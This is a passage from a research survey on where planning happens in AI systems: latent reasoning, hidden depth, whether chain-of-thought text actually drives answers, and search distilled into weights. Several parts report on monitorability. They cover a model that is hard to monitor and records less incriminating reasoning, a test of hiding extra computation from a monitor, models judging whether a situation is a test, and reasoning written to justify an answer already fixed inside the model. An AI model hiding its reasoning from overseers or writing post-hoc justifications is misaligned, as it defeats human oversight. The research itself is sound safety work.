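The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, keeps the written token and adds a hidden channel. The network multiplies its last top-layer state by a learned matrix. It also uses the new token to compute gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each part of the state gets through. The gated state is the input to the next forward pass. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a pass.

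Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction training, a model from one of the largest runs scored 45.4% on competition mathematics problems with the channel off and 49.0% with it on. An ordinary transformer trained on a trillion tokens scored 47.4%. On a programming test, the channel raised the score only from 45.7% to 46.4%, while the trillion-token model scored 50.0%. Before instruction training, models often wrote shorter solutions with the channel on, as one would expect if they kept some intermediate results in the hidden state, but this effect was weaker afterwards.

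In principle, a 420-token answer now allows a hidden chain 420 forward passes long. The trained models seem to use very little of that length. One piece of evidence comes from training. Feeding back states one token at a time would be too slow, so Wang and colleagues run the network over the whole text in parallel several times, and each run moves every state forward by one position. The states almost stop changing after about three runs.

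Wang and colleagues also took four written solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's internal states from the text alone. Three parallel runs were enough to predict the same next token as the original token-by-token process in 99.88% of positions. This suggests that the model did not rely on a hidden computation hundreds of passes long, which three runs could hardly have reproduced. Wang and colleagues use the result to save computing time and do not draw this conclusion. The models were small, and training never used more than three runs, so it did little to encourage longer chains. Reinforcement learning with the channel on might encourage them.

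Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a more elaborate version, called Attention Latent Feedback, in November. They suspected that the top layer is a poor source of feedback because it specializes in choosing the next token, and the model receives that token anyway. When they tried feeding back each layer in turn, the best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in another. They therefore let each part of the network read what the parts at its own depth and above produced for the previous token, and learn how much weight to give each one.

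In a model with 4 billion weights, this raised the average score on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0% with about 1% more computation per token. It also predicted text better than the full-bandwidth design at all three sizes tested. Most of the improvement in prediction came from nearby layers. When each part could read only its own depth and the next three, the model kept 89% to 94% of the gain. Better prediction shows that the extra information is useful, but it doesn't show that the model carries out a longer chain of reasoning, because a richer summary of the last token could help without one.

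### What developers say about closed models

For closed models, outsiders depend on what companies disclose. In the most specific public statement so far, Pachocki said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI also says it limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning readable, and Pachocki promised more architectural details later, as Kahn reports. Thinking Machines, another American developer, runs the middle layers of its Inkling 2 Mini three times per token, according to Xiong and colleagues.

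A factor of two is small compared with what latent reasoning would allow, but large compared with the recent trend: at the pace of open-weight models, doubling depth takes three to four years. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They would be surprised if any closed model that reasons in text had more than twice the 17,000 steps of the deepest open ones. Several of the experts in Kahn's report worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

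Measuring opaque depth also assumes that written reasoning is what it appears to be. If a model could hide one line of thought inside text about something else, the hidden chain could be much longer than the measured depth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra does this, although the company found Astra less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes a test in which Astra had to solve an extra mathematics problem while working on something else. Astra could solve the problem, but a second model checking for unrelated mathematics always detected it.

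### How hard a question models can answer directly

We can't tell from an upper bound on steps what models do with them. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

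Each question has an estimate of how long a person would take to answer it with pencil, paper and a calculator. Models do worse on questions that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. Models' horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days.

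Many of the human times are rough. Some benchmarks came with measured times, the researchers ran small trials for others, and they had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimate the rest. The trend was similar when they used only questions with measured times.

Another measure of difficulty doesn't rely on human times. An older reasoning model, o3-mini, attempted each question eight times, and the question's difficulty was the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions correctly at a difficulty of about 1,500 tokens. o3-mini needed about 1,500 forward passes to write that many tokens, and GPT-5.5 can't have fitted all of their serial steps into one pass. Much of what o3-mini wrote was probably unnecessary, could have been done in parallel, or covered steps that GPT-5.5 could skip because it recognized the problem.

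Depth explains little of the trend. A horizon that doubles every 373 days grows more than a hundredfold in seven years, while depth growing at 22% a year would only quadruple. Later models are also wider and hold far more knowledge, so the machine has improved in ways other than depth, and training has found better programs for it. The trend doesn't show how much each of these two causes contributed. But it does show that a weak score from one generation of models doesn't establish a limit on what networks of about the same depth can do.

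The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put Astra's horizon on mathematics without reasoning tokens at about 30 minutes, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. The article's prediction, based on the model's general ability, had been 5 to 9 minutes. The institute warned that some test questions may have been in the training data, which would inflate the result. If the estimate is right, the horizon grew roughly tenfold from GPT-5.5 to Astra, while depth probably grew by a factor of three at most. OpenAI says architecture does not explain why Astra is harder to monitor, but Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be an important part of the explanation.

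### Why three minutes is not three minutes of search

The horizon measures how hard a question is for people, and the same question may be easy for a model that has stored the answer or a rule for finding it. Someone who doesn't know a formula may spend three minutes deriving it, while a model that has stored it answers at once, as a chess program does with its opening book. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, though they included many that require reasoning.

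The path-finding puzzles measure serial work better because memory doesn't help with them. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 managed at most seven steps. A person with a pencil could probably trace eight or nine steps in well under three minutes. A model can therefore have a time horizon of minutes on a broad set of questions and still fail on a short task made up entirely of dependent steps.

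The measured horizon could also be too low for other reasons. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, and better prompts or some practice might improve their scores. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as a lower bound on what a model could work out without writing out its reasoning. They think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for a complex long-term plan to gain power. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 25 minutes in 2030.

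### Comparison with agents that reason in text

Models can do far longer tasks when they are allowed to write out their reasoning, use tools and try again. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on its largely software-based tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). These horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, while the horizon without reasoning tokens only doubles in that time.

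The 540-fold difference between three minutes and twenty-seven hours does not measure the benefit of reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5 is older than the best models in METR's report. The tasks also differ, because a benchmark question usually has one short answer, while a software task may consist of many small jobs of a few minutes each. METR's agents can also run their code and read the error messages. In the terms used here, they are programs for a system with outside tools, and those tools can supply information that reasoning alone would not produce.

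Ward and colleagues make a somewhat closer comparison with an earlier METR study by Kwa and colleagues, whose method of calculating horizons they adopted. In that study, the horizon for agents that reason in text doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the horizon without reasoning. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. This conclusion fits the slow growth in model depth, since developers can add serial steps much more easily by letting a model write for longer than by adding layers.

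But the two trends come from different tasks, and developers have recently put much of their effort into training models to reason in writing. A model trained as much to answer directly might do better without reasoning tokens than any current model. A longer horizon also doesn't show that the extra tokens contain a search. An agent can use 10,000 tokens to compare plans, or to carry out one plan and fix errors as they appear.

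## Where in an AI system goal-directed computation would be located

Suppose an agent built on a language model finds the cheapest route from Lisbon to Osaka. An outside observer may be unable to tell where the comparison of routes happened, or whether there was one. The agent may have called a booking site whose software compared thousands of routes. It may have listed a few routes in its written reasoning and added up the fares, or weighed two hub airports against each other within one forward pass. Or it may have compared nothing, because routes through Helsinki did well in training and the weights now produce that answer directly.

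Goal-directed computation is any computation that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It includes both search and following a known plan step by step. The table lists six places where it could happen.

| Place | Machine it presupposes | Strongest argument for planning there | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Any, since the comparing is over before the machine runs | Training happens once and can use far more compute than a single decision | Good plans in situations very unlike those in training |
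| Heuristics in the weights | Any with enough memory | Layers that recognize patterns may score better than layers that search | Signs of a rejected second plan, where editing its rating changes the choice |
| Single forward pass | Fixed-depth network | Wide layers can follow many short lines in parallel | Accuracy at chance as soon as a task needs several dependent steps |
| Latent state carried between steps | Recurrent network, or token loop with latent feedback | The state can hold an unfinished plan that improves with time | Equally good plans after someone wipes the state between steps |
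| Written reasoning | Token loop | A standard transformer has no other way to continue a long computation | The same choices on hard tasks after someone alters the text |
| Outside program | System with tools | Ordinary software can search exactly and for as long as necessary | Almost the same score without the program |

The first two places are linked, because if a network answers from heuristics, the comparing happened while training adjusted its weights. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues thought this was usual for models in 2019, because developers spent far more compute on training a model than on running it. But training compares settings of the weights rather than routes to Osaka, and it can't account for a fare that changed this morning.

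### The argument from serial steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the main argument for expecting long plans in a model's written reasoning. A standard transformer can take only a limited number of serial steps in one forward pass, and it gets more only by writing tokens. So if a plan needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, the model must do part of the work in the text.

This applies to fewer plans than one might expect, because a plan with many actions doesn't always need many dependent steps. A wide network can evaluate many sequences of actions in parallel, and with the doubling method for graphs it can search far ahead using few layers. The relevant measure is the longest chain of dependent steps that no parallel method can shorten. Theorists believe that planning with uncertain outcomes involves such chains, but many everyday plans may not.

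Even when a model has to work through a problem in text, it may not compare plans there. It could compare several next steps inside each forward pass and write down only the one it picked, so the text would contain the whole plan but none of the rejected options. Xiang and colleagues point out that textbooks similarly print the finished proof and leave out the failed attempts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also need a reason to think that people can understand what the model writes. They argue that models learn to write mainly by imitating human text. Training that rewards correct answers also pushes the text to be useful for solving problems, whether or not people can follow it. They think this training has shaped the text less than imitation so far, but that more of it could change that.

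The argument assumes that the top layer's state must become text before it returns to the bottom layer. With latent feedback, the state returns without becoming text, although the full-bandwidth models seemed to make little use of this.

An agent can also avoid long chains of computation by taking a step, looking at the result and working out the next step from there. The world then stores the intermediate results. Chapman's Blockhead worked this way.

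### Where the goal is kept

A model might deliberate in text about a goal that is stored somewhere else. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside a 64-layer Qwen model that writes code, in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. Each prompt listed two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and the model did them in order. They copied the output of 122 attention heads at one token into a separate run of the model and asked it to describe the operation. When the token was three before the start of a task's code, the description matched that task about 90% of the time.

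This signal lasted while the model wrote the code, often for well over 30 tokens. That is puzzling because the goal becomes readable only after layer 40. If the goal were passed from each token to the next, each step would use up a layer, and the chain would end after 24 tokens.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model often rereads the task list, compares it with the code so far and works out what is left to do, rather than carrying the goal forward. To test this, they replaced what 250 attention heads retrieved from the task list with internal states from a prompt that had a different next task. About 94% of the time, the model then wrote code for the other prompt's task, even in a different programming language.

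In another test, the researchers replaced the attention heads' queries with those from a run in which the model had already finished more tasks. The model then skipped to the predicted task 57% of the time, compared with 3% when they did the same with randomly chosen heads. They acknowledge that these heads are only part of the mechanism.

In these experiments the goal stays in the prompt, and the model repeatedly recovers it from there in its forward passes. The model pursues the goal without searching, because the prompt supplies both the tasks and their order. A goal learned in training would not have to be carried from one pass to the next either, since every pass uses the same weights.

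A tendency stored in the weights can also interfere with a goal given in the prompt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through small grids to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

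Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's coming moves from its internal state. The probes predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Longer sequences were easier to read beforehand. The probes got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, while random guessing would manage 0.1%. (Guessing that routes tend to go straight would do better than that.)

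The model may therefore have a rough route before it writes anything, and writing out its reasoning may then make the next move more definite. But these results don't show that the model uses the route. Editing the internal state changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited all the layers at once.

### Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

If a model plans in the text it writes, altering that text should disrupt the plan. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They used questions the model had originally answered correctly. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems.

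Jia and Mu had altered numbers or operations in the school mathematics problems and arguments in the other questions, so they also tried the opposite combinations. Altered arguments caused errors in only 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, while altered numbers caused errors in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic. Task difficulty mattered far more than the type of alteration.

A model that recovers from an altered step may still have relied on its text, because it may redo the step as it continues writing. The experiment measures how much an answer depends on one written step, but the answer may depend much more on the text as a whole.

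*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied when models settle on an answer by comparing probes with a second model that read only the text. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved as the model wrote.

The researchers measured the gap between the two rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, the gap was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text lagged behind its internal state even on the hard science questions.

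Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. Usually, a single sentence produced most of the model's shift toward its final answer. This sentence came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers up to that point, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it.

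Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the question. This seems to conflict with the results of Boppana and colleagues, but the two studies may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. The text probably matters least on those questions.

Some of the text before the decisive sentence resembles search. In many runs, the model became confident in one answer and then replaced it with another. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, these runs averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for runs that went straight to the final answer. Separate runs on the same problem tended to go through the same intermediate answers. The model was generating and rejecting candidate answers, but the experiment doesn't show how it evaluated them.

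A model may make simpler choices before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call an outside tool. Probes applied just before the first reasoning token scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the model's internal state towards the opposite choice reversed up to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test.

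In one example, a user asked for a song, but the model's only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it wrote reasoning to justify setting the volume to 100, and did so. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, likewise found that they could often predict instruction-trained models' answers from the internal state before any reasoning, and could often reverse those answers by changing that state.

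Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the push while the model wrote, so they can't tell an early decision from a bias that acts throughout. Whether to call a tool is also a single choice, and one forward pass has plenty of depth to make it. If the argument from serial steps is right, text should matter most when a problem is too long for one pass, and the results on easy and hard questions broadly agree with this.

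### How search results move into the weights

Planning can start in a search algorithm and end up in a neural network. The standard example is AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself. Given a position, its network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each move. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that these outputs guide a tree search through possible future moves. The search usually produces better move probabilities than the network's initial ones, and training then adjusts the network to produce the improved probabilities directly.

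Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%. The search follows the sacrifice to a checkmate and raises the probability to 70%. Training then increases the network's own probability for this move and, because the same weights handle every position, for similar sacrifices elsewhere. After enough games, the network gives such moves a high probability without any search, and the next search can start from these better probabilities.

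The weights now encode the result of the search but may not encode its method. The network may have learned which patterns make a sacrifice work. It may also have learned to run a small search in its layers, since that is one way to predict the outcome of a larger search.

The same process works in language models. Xiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2024), who tested a Llama model with 7 billion weights on school mathematics problems. The model solved 41.4% by itself and 51.9% with a tree search. After training on the results of the search, it solved 47.9% by itself, which was more than half of the improvement that search had provided. Adding search to the newly trained model, with an updated evaluator, raised the figure to 56.5%.

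Computation can also move from text into the model's layers, as it did in the star-graph experiments when researchers gradually removed the written steps. Something similar may happen when large models solve easy problems. Xiang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote about as much as people do on the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark, but far more on the hard ones. They suggest that a single pass can handle each step of an easy solution, while hard problems need the exploration that published solutions omit.

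### Trading training against search

Jones (2021) measured how much search extra training can replace in AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The players could search up to 512 positions before each move. Each tenfold increase in training compute let them play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, down to a minimum of one position. At that rate, a network of the same size would need about 200 times as much training compute to play as well with one position as it had with 512.

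Jones explains that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions. Training therefore takes much more compute, but it happens only once. Suppose training takes as much compute as a million searches. Ten times as much training adds the equivalent of 9 million searches and cuts the compute for each later search by 14/15, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 million moves.

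Developers therefore have more reason to move planning into training if they expect to run a system often. The definition of bounded optimality ignores the computation used in training, because l_opt is the best program for the machine no matter how much computation it took to find. Xiang and colleagues note that in Hex, more search improved play at every stage of training, so extra training did not make search useless.

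The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, gives similar figures for language models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. One model needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, since models with less training compute tend to have fewer weights and use less compute per token. MIRI adds that there are limits to trading training compute for inference compute.

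*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers how developers should train a model that will make several attempts at each problem. With N weights, D training tokens and k attempts, training compute is about 6ND and compute for the attempts is 2Nk. Each attempt takes less compute when the model has fewer weights, so the best choice is a small model trained on much more text than usual. But the calculation counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so the system also needs a way to recognize the correct one.

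In a simplified mathematical model from *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training if the evaluator is good and the task is easy enough. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

### Search that designers build in

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network may be less likely to learn its own search if designers put a search routine around it, such as AlphaZero's tree search. The designers have already supplied the method of optimization, so the network only has to supply the evaluations that guide it. An internal search can add less when the outer routine searches more thoroughly.

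For example, suppose a chess network wins half its games without any search, and using some of its layers to look ahead would raise this to 60%. Using the same layers to judge positions better would raise it only to 54%. The best weights for the network alone would therefore look ahead. Now add a tree search that already wins 80% of games. Internal look-ahead might raise this to only 82%, because it mostly repeats what the tree search does, while better judgement might raise it to 84%. The best weights would then use those layers for judgement. (All these figures are invented.)

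AlphaZero's training creates pressure toward internal search because it rewards the network for predicting which moves the tree search will choose, and looking ahead internally can help with that. Leela's network represents future moves even though it normally plays with a tree search around it. Built-in search can therefore make internal search less useful during play but more useful during training.

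The argument also applies to written reasoning. This may be why the models that counted digits in their text did not count ahead in their layers.

### Mixtures of heuristics and partial search

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, argue that researchers should not expect to find a separate search module inside a network. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to work through many lines but has intuitions from years of doing so. They expect networks to use a similar mixture of heuristics and partial search, and expect the share of search to grow gradually as models improve.

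Their main reason is limited space, since a network without recurrence needs a separate copy of an operation in every layer that repeats it. They think a network that used n layers for n steps of search would probably do worse than one that used those layers for heuristics. They say recurrent networks would need a different analysis.

Hobbhahn and Peigné also predicted that networks trained on mazes and small optimization problems would not solve them by applying one procedure repeatedly. Later results only partly support this. The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained to find paths do repeat an operation from layer to layer. The Sokoban network also repeats its path-building steps, but the prediction doesn't clearly apply to it because it is recurrent. Its rough competition between a few routes is still much closer to the mixture Hobbhahn and Peigné describe than to a full tree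 search.

### When the system searches and the network does not

While AlphaZero is playing, its network may only recognize patterns, rating positions and moves while the tree search compares lines of play. If so, the whole system searches but the network does not, and whether AlphaZero searches depends on which of the two is taken as the machine. The choice of machine can also matter when there is no outside program. In Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction, the token loop searches but a single forward pass does not.

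The goal can also be divided between components. AlphaZero's search routine includes the rules of the game, so it can recognize a win. When a line of play stops before the game ends, the routine relies on the network's estimate of who is ahead. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, the system will steer towards such positions, even though the network does not compare plans.

The system optimizes for something the network learned, even though a network like this is not a mesa-optimizer. A researcher who looked for search only inside the network would miss this optimization.
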